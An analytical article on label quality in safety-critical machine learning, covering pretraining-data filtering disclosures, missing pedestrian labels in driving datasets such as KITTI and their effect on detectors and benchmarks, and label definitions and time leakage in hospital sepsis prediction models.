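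The evidence also comes from models much smaller than the most advanced ones, which the AI Act identifies using a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 3 × 10²², or roughly a 300th of that.

Developers' own documents give little justification for their filtering choices. OpenAI's model card for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), states that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal details and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account, in what several leading developers had published, of what they removed, how, how much, or how they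 checked the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still found that model cards often omit the amount of data filtered.

Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. Safety is a better reason for some of this secrecy. A published list of removed documents would help malicious people find hazardous text, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs. But safety doesn't justify withholding the share of documents removed, the filter's threshold, or its miss rate on a sample of real documents labelled by experts. A developer could publish those figures and show the rest to the AI Office in confidence.

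## Pedestrians missing from the labels of driving datasets

Many of the people pictured in driving datasets have no label. Annotators overlooked some of them and skipped others because the labelling rules allowed it.

### Labelling rules that affect safety

Annotators draw a box around each object in a street picture and choose its class from a fixed list. In KITTI, a public dataset from 2012 that researchers still use to compare detectors, the classes include car, cyclist, pedestrian and sitting person. KITTI's annotators could also mark part of a picture as a "don't care" region to show that it contains objects they did not label. Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes, similarly let annotators give a whole group one label. These shortcuts save a great deal of work, but the training program has to skip the regions marked this way. If an engineer forgets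 to set this up, the detector learns to treat a distant crowd as empty street.

A minimum size also saves work, and researchers who use KITTI often count only objects at least 25 or 40 pixels tall. An object's height in the picture is its real height times the camera's focal length, divided by its distance from the camera. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 25 pixels tall at 49 metres and 40 pixels tall at 31 metres. A 25-pixel minimum would therefore include adults almost to the 50 metres that Gauerhof and colleagues require, but would leave out a child 1.1 metres tall who is more than 32 metres away.

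Annotators also need to know whether to box the hidden part of a person. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) gave no instruction on this in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, and some of their annotators estimated the whole body while others boxed only what they could see. Both are valid, but the choice matters if the driving system judges distance from the height of the box. Suppose a parked car hides an adult from the waist down. A box around the visible half is half as tall as one around the whole body, so someone 20 metres away seems to be at 40 metres. Boxing the whole body, as Hawkins's requirement DR3 does for signs, avoids this error but makes the annotator guess where the feet are.

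The list of classes can have gaps too. In an interview reported in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), an expert said it had been unclear whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. KITTI has no class for this person. If the annotator chooses "pedestrian", the car may expect someone riding at 20 kilometres an hour (5.6 metres a second) to move at a walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second. If the annotator leaves the person out, the detector learns to ignore scooter riders. Someone lying in the road can also fall outside the classes. In the 2025 study, only people who were standing, walking or running counted as pedestrians, which is sensible for matching KITTI's classes but a poor rule for deciding when to brake.

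### How a missing label changes the detector

A detector scores many regions of a picture for how likely each is to contain an object. In training, a region counts as background unless it overlaps sufficiently with a labelled box. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) explains that a detector may correctly locate an unlabelled person with a probability close to 1, but the training procedure treats 0 as the right answer.

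The usual loss for a region with score p is −ln(p) if the region has a label and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 for a labelled pedestrian and 2.30, about 22 times as much, for an unlabelled one. Training reduces the loss for the unlabelled pedestrian by lowering its score.

The labelled pedestrians pull the score back up, so the result depends on the proportions. Suppose a share m of the pedestrians of a certain kind, such as distant people in shade, have no label, and that the detector cannot tell them from the labelled ones. The average loss for a score p is then

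−(1 − m) × ln(p) − m × ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest at p = 1 − m. If 40% of these pedestrians have no label, the detector minimises its training loss by giving all of them a score of 0.6. A car that ignores detections below 0.7 would then miss every one of them, including those who look just like people the annotators did label. Real detectors use more complicated losses and don't train on every background region, so the numbers will differ, but missing labels still tend to lower the scores.

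The harm also depends on the type of detector. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify them. In experiments for *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018), missing labels had little effect on the proposals and mostly harmed the classification. One-stage detectors do both at once, which makes them faster and lighter, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider them less robust to missing labels (*Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, 2020).

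One remedy is to stop treating a region's lack of a label as proof that it contains no object. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) is based on the observation that existing labels are mostly right, but a region without one may still contain an object. *SparseDet* (2022) similarly treats a region that looks strongly like an object but matches no label as unlabelled instead of as background. The drawback is that a poster of a person also looks strongly like an object, and the car may brake for posters if the detector is no longer penalised for reporting them during training.

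### How a missing label changes the test

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 have no label. A detector finds 95% of the labelled pedestrians but only 50% of the unlabelled ones, who tend to be smaller or partly hidden.

| | Pedestrians | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Unlabelled | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 905 | 90.5% |

The test program checks the detector against only the 900 labelled people, so it reports 45 misses and a recall of 95%. The detector actually misses 95 people, which makes its true recall 90.5%.

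The program also counts as false alarms the 50 unlabelled people that the detector found. An engineer who wants fewer false alarms may raise the minimum score for a detection, which will make the detector miss more real people. This change would look like a mistake on the corrected test.

### Counting the missing pedestrians in KITTI

For the 2025 study, researchers at Osnabrück University and the data-quality company Quality Match relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which together originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Several annotators searched each image for people. Others then said whether each box showed a real human and what that person was doing. The researchers calculated the probability that a box showed a pedestrian by multiplying the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "standing, walking or running".

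The number of overlooked pedestrians depends heavily on who counts:

| Pedestrians included | Probability at least 0.5 | Probability at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any height, whole picture | 683 | 272 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, whole picture | 454 | 218 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions | 228 | 97 |
| At least 40 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions | 91 | 42 |

The 42 pedestrians in the last row are the most solid evidence, because Penquitt and colleagues show a picture of each one with its file name, so anyone can check them. They make up 4.5% of the total when added to the original labels. The paper's headline figure of 18% is less certain. It combines the 97 overlooked pedestrians in the third row with 109 whose original box overlapped the new one by less than half, and a different rule for labelling hidden body parts could explain some of those mismatches.

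### Convention or error

In September 2026 the Osnabrück researchers published a much larger study with colleagues at the University of Wuppertal and the self-driving company Wayve. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled pictures from KITTI, Cityscapes, COCO and Pascal VOC, another set of everyday scenes. They used a three-stage procedure:

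1. Three annotators in turn mark a point on every object of one class, including doubtful ones. Each sees the earlier points and adds any that are missing.
2. One annotator draws a tight box around each marked object, and another checks it.
3. At least 11 annotators choose a class for each box or answer "can't solve".

Doubtful objects received further votes, up to 44, and experts removed duplicate boxes. The team paid €22,500 for 5,000 hours of annotation, at €4.50 an hour, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a car.

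| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Objects missed by original labels | Objects missed by new labels | Missing labels, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |

To get the figures in the two "missed" columns, experts searched 500 or 600 pictures per dataset for every visible object. The stricter count in the last column includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had a probability of at least 0.8, and is given as a share of the original labels.

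KITTI has the largest gap between the two measures, and its labelling conventions explain most of it. The new labels include 22,710 objects with no counterpart in the original labels. About 16,060 of them (71%) are in "don't care" regions, where KITTI's annotators had declared that labels were missing. Another 4,785 (21%) are outside those regions but less than 25 pixels tall. The remaining 1,865 (8%) are outside those regions and at least 25 pixels tall, so a user of the dataset would expect them to be labelled. Some of these are debatable, since 578 have a probability below 0.8.

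It is hard to tell whether the small objects are errors without an explicit labelling policy to check them against. The 2025 paper attributes the 25-pixel minimum to KITTI's labelling guidelines, but the 2026 paper reports that no explicit policy for KITTI was available, so the team inferred one from the existing labels.

The distinction matters less for a car, because it can injure a person in a "don't care" region as easily as anyone else. The stricter count also leaves out some people covered by the 50-metre requirement, since an adult in KITTI reaches the 40-pixel minimum height only within about 31 metres. Lowering the minimum to 25 pixels raises the number of clearly recognisable missing objects from 961 to 3,502, or 8.8% of the original labels. A safety argument that relies on a label error rate should therefore state which objects were counted, preferably by giving a distance in metres.

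The new labels have errors too. The 2025 study ended with 1,567 pedestrians and the 2026 study with 1,469, in what appear to be the same 1,497 pictures. The 2026 team also found 849 original KITTI boxes with no counterpart among its new ones, and on review its experts accepted 594 of them as real objects that the more careful procedure had missed. A team that relabels a dataset should check the old labels against the new ones before discarding any.

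### Detector scores on the corrected labels

Penquitt and colleagues then tested six detectors on the original labels and on the new labels that had a probability of at least 0.8. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision on KITTI, in per cent.

| Detector | Trained further on KITTI | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
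| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The detectors trained on KITTI's labels had learned KITTI's labelling conventions, including which people to leave out. Grounding DINO, which detects objects that a user names in text, rose from fourth place to first, presumably because many of the detections counted as false alarms were real objects.

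Small objects missing from the labels cannot explain the whole change, because on large objects alone, RT-DETR-L's score fell from 80.2 to 44.4 and Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. Different rules for drawing boxes or choosing classes probably contributed, though the paper doesn't separate these causes. RT-DETR-L's lower score therefore doesn't show that it overlooks two thirds of the objects on the road.

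The paper describes the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where scores mostly fell by a few points and Grounding DINO stayed first. On Cityscapes the leader changed, but the original leader had been ahead by only 0.1 points. The change on KITTI is much larger, and a company that chose its detector by the original KITTI scores might have chosen a different one with the new labels.

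Training on the new KITTI labels raised the scores of the three trained detectors by 28 to 34 points on the new labels and lowered them by 36 to 44 points on the old ones. This mainly shows that a detector does best under the labelling rules it was trained with, as the runway detectors did with "extended" runways. Cityscapes better indicates the benefit of correcting errors, because its two sets of labels are more alike. Training on its new labels raised scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points on those labels and barely changed them on the old ones. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels.

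### Software that searches for label errors

Relabelling everything is slow, so engineers would like software that flags likely errors. Most such tools compare the labels with a trained detector's output, much as the engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues did, and an annotator checks each proposed error.

Developers usually test tools for detecting label errors on errors they have deliberately introduced. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) randomly deleted labels from Cityscapes, changed the classes of others, or added labels for objects that did not exist. It trained a model to find these changes, then also tested the model on real errors.

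| Errors in Cityscapes | Number of errors | Found | False proposals | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 3,106 | 2,975 | 4,423 | 95.8% | 40.2% |
| Real | 459 | 323 | 4,568 | 70.4% | 6.6% |

Precision fell mostly because there were fewer errors to find, as with the stop signs on the road. Even if the tool had found 95.8% of the real errors, its precision would have been only about 9%. An annotator would still have to check 11 proposals to find one error, compared with 15 at the measured precision.

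The fall in recall is more worrying. A randomly deleted label belongs to an object that an annotator saw, so a detector can usually detect it too, but real missing labels tend to belong to objects that are hard to see. The team compiled its list of 459 real errors from the proposals of this tool and one other, so the list omits any error that both tools missed. The true recall may therefore be even lower than 70.4%.

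The tools tested in the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians had the same limit. A team that uses a detector to search for missing people will tend to find those that detectors already pick up. The study's new labels revealed 330 missing or badly placed boxes among clearly recognisable pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall. One of the two detectors behind the tools could find at most 186 of these errors, and the other at most 260. When smaller and less certain pedestrians were included, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. The tools still found 150 to 200 errors for no more than the cost of the cheapest human relabelling.

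The simplest ranking in the 2026 study sorts the disagreements by how confident the detector is, and it beat three more elaborate methods on all four datasets. On KITTI, 57% of its proposals were real errors, and it found 62% of all errors. When only large and clear errors counted, one of the other methods, MetaDetect, did better on three of the four datasets. An engineer could reasonably start with the simple ranking and also have people search a random sample of pictures from scratch, which is the only way to estimate how many errors the software missed.

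Relabelling can also introduce more errors than it removes, as Penquitt and colleagues found for low-quality methods in their 2025 study. The one that took the least work asked 11 people only whether the box showed a pedestrian. The best labels used about 48 answers per box and took roughly three times as long to check.

### Instructions lost between companies

Relabelling shows how many labels are missing but not why. To find the causes, Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker, its suppliers and an annotation company. They sorted the problems the experts described into 18 types: six of completeness (such as omitted edge cases), five of accuracy (such as wrong classes) and seven of consistency (such as disagreement between annotators).

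Many of the problems arise when work passes between companies. A carmaker writes requirements for a supplier, the supplier turns them into instructions for an annotation company, and that company trains its annotators. One researcher described instructions that were incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators. A machine-learning expert at a carmaker said that teams that label their own data often pass on details in meetings and forget them. In another project, the list of classes came from the United States and did not include trams.

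Longer instructions don't necessarily help. One annotation expert complained of 140-page guidelines, while others complained of vague ones. Annotators often don't know what the labels are for, and according to one interviewee, they say they could do better work if they knew. This is plausible for the scooter rider, because an annotator who knows that the car will brake for whatever has a label is more likely to draw the box, or at least to ask.

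Several experts described projects with no way to send questions or corrections back. A quality expert at an annotation company called this the most striking gap, because the same mistakes then recur. When software suggests the labels, annotators may also approve them without looking properly. They can then miss pedestrians the software overlooked, because those pedestrians have no suggested box to check.

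Interviews can reveal causes that leave no trace in a dataset, such as a forgotten meeting, but they are poor evidence of how often a cause operates or how much harm it does. An expert may remember one striking failure and forget many routine ones. Saeeda and colleagues also dropped problems with three mentions or fewer, which kept the list manageable but could have removed a rare but dangerous one. Four practitioners confirmed that the list was useful, and one of the researchers works at Kognic, an annotation company with an interest in the subject. A carmaker can still use the list to decide what to check, but it should then measure the errors in its own data.

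### When annotators disagree

Most datasets give each object a single class, which hides any doubt about the label. The 2026 study kept the annotators' votes instead. If eight of 11 annotators choose "pedestrian" and three answer "can't solve", the object gets a soft label of 0.73 for "pedestrian", where a forced label would just be "pedestrian". With only five votes for "pedestrian", the object might be left out of the labels for lack of a majority, and training would then treat a possible person as background.

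The best argument for soft labels in a safety-critical system is that a car should probably slow down for something that nearly half of the annotators took for a person. A detector trained on the votes could learn to give such an object a middling score, whereas one trained on forced labels learns to give confident scores to objects that people are unsure about.

Soft labels have shown a modest measured benefit so far. Penquitt and colleagues trained two detectors on soft labels and on the matching forced labels. With soft labels, RT-DETR's confidence became somewhat more accurate, while the results for YOLOv8 were mixed. They suspect that the gains were limited because other researchers had tuned the training methods for forced labels.

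Soft labels are also less precise than they look. If eight of 11 annotators vote "pedestrian", the 95% confidence interval for the share of all annotators who would do so is about 43% to 90%. The votes can also be biased, because annotators saw a suggested class before voting. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class received 90% of the votes on average, but only 73% when annotators saw no suggestion. KITTI showed no such bias. Soft labels also cannot recover pedestrians whom nobody marked in the first stage.

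A single label is useful because the car must either brake or not, and because a requirement such as "misses no more than one pedestrian in 20" needs a definite number of pedestrians. A test can also keep the annotators' separate votes and produce definite numbers by using different limits for different errors. For example, it could count a miss when the detector fails to detect something that at least 30% of annotators took for a person, and a false alarm only when it reports a person where fewer than 5% of them saw one. The limits would be a safety decision that a reviewer could see and dispute, instead of a by-product of majority voting.

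Before using the votes as soft labels, a team has to find out why the annotators disagreed. If the picture is dark and blurred, the soft label records real uncertainty about what it shows. If half the annotators class a scooter rider as a pedestrian and half as a cyclist, they may all have seen the rider clearly. More votes won't settle that disagreement, so whoever wrote the instructions should decide how to class scooter riders.

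## A hospital sepsis alarm and the moment a patient counts as ill

Sepsis is harder to label in hospital records than a pedestrian in a street picture, because doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which organs start to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. To train and test this software, someone has to decide which past patients had sepsis and when each became ill.

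### Training labels based on doctors' decisions

The best-known of these alarms is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released in 2018. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

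In the training data, a patient counted as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. The sepsis was labelled as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who was ill. Andrew Wong, who led the first independent test of the model, told MedCity News that Epic had in effect trained it to identify patients who would be billed for sepsis (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised was probably not billed for it, and so was labelled as not having sepsis. As with the missing pedestrian labels, training then lowers the scores of similar patients, who would benefit most from an alarm.

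The timing of the label causes a separate problem. Shortly before doctors treat sepsis, they often order tests because they already suspect it, and those orders appear in the record. The model also used antibiotics as an input. This is defensible because a patient taking antibiotics for pneumonia has an infection that could turn into sepsis. But a doctor may also have ordered the antibiotics because of suspected sepsis, in which case a higher score only reflects the doctor's existing suspicion.

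### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. They counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met clinical criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure, so a billing code alone was not enough. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

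Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. MedCity News made the common mistake of describing this as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time. At Michigan's alert threshold of six, the model classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly, compared with 93% for an alarm that never went off.

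Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the alarm's sensitivity at that threshold was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it did not go off, was 83%.

The alarm's precision, or share of true alarms, depends on these two figures and on prevalence, the share of patients who have sepsis:

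true share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.33 × 0.07) ÷ (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) = 0.0231 ÷ 0.1812 ≈ 13%

If 7% of patients have sepsis, the alarm would flag about 23 patients with sepsis and 158 without it in every 1,000 hospitalisations, a precision of about 13%. The published figure is 12% because the exact prevalence was slightly below 7%. Precision falls when real cases are rarer, so at a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, about 4% of alerts would be correct if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

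Most of the true alarms also gave staff no new information. Of the 843 sepsis cases the alarm detected, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The alarm flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check about 38 to find one such patient. The other alarms took up their time and could have led them to ignore later ones.

Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it misses more than two thirds of the cases and can't improve the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Karandeep Singh, another of the Michigan researchers, gave a fairer account of the dispute, saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

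### One model scored at three cut-off times

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and gave each one the highest score the model produced before a cut-off time. They then repeated the test with earlier cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | True alarms |
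|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for treatment or tests | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and patients were the same in every row. An invented patient shows why the results differ so much:

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The patient has a slight fever | 3 |
| 09:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 4 |
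| 09:15 | The orders are now in the record | 8 |
| 10:00 | The patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 9 |
| 15:00 | The patient's kidneys are failing | 30 |

With an alert threshold of six, the whole-stay test counts this patient as a success because the score reached 30. The second test does too, because the score was 8 before the patient met the criteria. The third test counts the patient as a miss, because the highest score so far was only 4 when the doctor acted at 09:00. The alarm went off 15 minutes later.

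This is leakage through time, because the data come from the right patient but were recorded after a prediction would have been useful. In the whole-stay test, the model can use the symptoms of sepsis that has already developed. The second test removes scores produced after the patient met the sepsis criteria, but keeps those produced between the doctor's first order and that point. At Michigan, the order came before the patient met the criteria in 85% of sepsis cases. When Kamran and colleagues removed the scores produced after the order too, 5% of alarms were true. Staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random, since about 5% of patients had sepsis.

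Leakage explains only part of the final drop, because the record contains less information for any model to use earlier in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. On a crude comparison, more than half of Epic's 0.15 drop would have happened without access to orders.

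The cut-offs may also slightly understate the model's performance. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and had far more time to reach a high score by chance. That could lower the AUC of any alarm, but it doesn't excuse this one's performance, since the simple model had almost the same results without using any orders.

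Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients. The objection is reasonable in principle, because an alarm that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment, but the evidence for it is weak. One study by Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alarm was introduced, but it used billing codes to identify the patients. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

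### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum. It can be trained on a hospital's own records, and its training label is based on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

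*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that the new version can give staff information they don't already have.

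At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of alarms were still false. The thresholds ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although no alarm could have given them a full hour's warning.

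The choice of patients also affects the AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The 2021 test covered only admitted patients, so comparing its 0.63 with the new version's 0.89 exaggerates the improvement. Running both versions on the same patients is fairer, as in the study at four health systems. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) also did this in an emergency department, where the new version's AUC was 0.90 and the old one's was 0.77.

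Researchers also have to choose whether to evaluate the alarm by patient or by individual prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for 31,951 hospitalisations in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using the new version without local training. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alarms were true. They then checked every hour whether a high recent score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of true alarms to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one. The second test is closer to what nurses and doctors experience, because they receive alarms hour by hour, but its results depend on the chosen time window. A hospital needs the results of both tests before it decides how staff should respond to an alarm.

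### Clinical criteria still depend on doctors

Replacing billing codes with clinical criteria improved the label, but it still depends on doctors' decisions. Hospitals usually apply Sepsis-3 to their records by looking for signs of organ failure together with a suspected infection. They count an infection as suspected if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody suspected an infection, the patient doesn't count as having sepsis, so the alarm's failure to flag them doesn't count as a miss. The studies of the new version therefore can't measure how often it finds septic patients whom doctors never treat.

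An alarm in live use can help create the label it is judged against. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version. This is only somewhat reassuring, because all four health systems had already been using the old alarm, which may have inflated the earlier rate too. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

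They also compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis, each with its own rule for when sepsis begins. The last two columns use thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | Main use | Start of sepsis | Cases | AUC | True alarms | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
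| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | Signs of inflammation and organ failure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | Culture, antibiotics and organ failure | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A developer could more than double the number of cases or triple the length of the warning by choosing a different definition of sepsis, without changing the model. Which definition gives the best result also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUC, but Sepsis-3 gives the largest share of true alarms, partly because it counts more patients as ill.

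Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the orders for cultures or antibiotics. This is weak reassurance, because their study's Sepsis-3 definition places the start of sepsis at the culture or the antibiotics, so the earlier cut-off removed little. The small drop they found for SEP-1 is more informative, because the starting point for SEP-1 depends on the patient's condition. Counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUC for Sepsis-3 to 0.75, but a related measure of precision rose, so the mix of patients had probably changed too.

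Even a consistent label can mark the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time, so a warning three hours before onset would have come four hours after they wanted to act. Eight cases are too few to set a general figure, and clinicians may be quicker to suspect sepsis in a written case than on a busy ward. But a team could use the same method to choose a better time for its label, by asking experienced clinicians when they would have wanted the alarm.

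### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

On 2 April 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. MedTech Dive describes it as the first AI tool the agency had authorised for predicting and diagnosing sepsis. The tool uses up to 22 measurements to place a patient in one of four groups, based on their risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours.

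For the validation study, three physicians reviewed each patient's records without seeing the software's score. They decided whether the patient had sepsis under Sepsis-3, whether an infection had caused the organ failure, and when the sepsis began. They could answer "indeterminate" but then also had to give their best guess. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports an AUC of 0.81 on 746 patients when the majority decided the label, and 0.84 when all three had to agree. The difference is well within the margin of error. If it is real, it is probably because the unanimous label leaves out the patients whose diagnosis is most debatable.

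Physicians can recognise that a patient's kidneys failed for a reason other than infection, which a rule applied to the records can easily miss. But three reviews per patient take a lot of time, which helps explain why this study covered 746 patients while the 2021 test covered 38,455 hospitalisations. Reviewers also see only what the original staff recorded, so they may miss a case if nobody ordered the relevant tests.

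The ImmunoScore also has a narrower purpose. According to the FDA's authorisation letter (2024), it is for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis and who have had a blood culture ordered. The doctor's suspicion is therefore part of the operational domain, and using it is not leakage. The 0.81 can't be compared directly with the results for Epic's models, which have to identify patients whom nobody suspects yet.

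### Rules for medical data, and whether they apply to hospital alarms

The ImmunoScore's authorisation created a new category of medical device with binding requirements. A company that wants to sell similar software must justify its label clinically and describe how it determined the label for both training and test data. Labels based on billing codes would be hard to defend under these rules. The FDA also requires separate test data from a representative group of patients and a plan for monitoring performance after the software is sold.

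*Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from IMDRF, an international forum of medical-device regulators, sets out voluntary principles for all medical devices that use AI. One is that training and test data should be independent, taking account of shared patients, sites and data-collection methods. Another is that the source of the labels, which IMDRF calls the "reference standard", should be fit for purpose, with documented reasons for choosing it and a clear understanding of its limits.

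Independent test data alone would not have revealed the leakage in Epic's original model. Michigan's patients were independent of the training data, which came from three other health systems, and the whole-stay AUC was still 0.87. The principle on reference standards is more relevant, as is a third principle, which calls for testing under clinically relevant conditions. For an alarm, this should mean counting only the scores that staff could have acted on, but IMDRF doesn't specify this. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, published in April 2026, builds on the principles.

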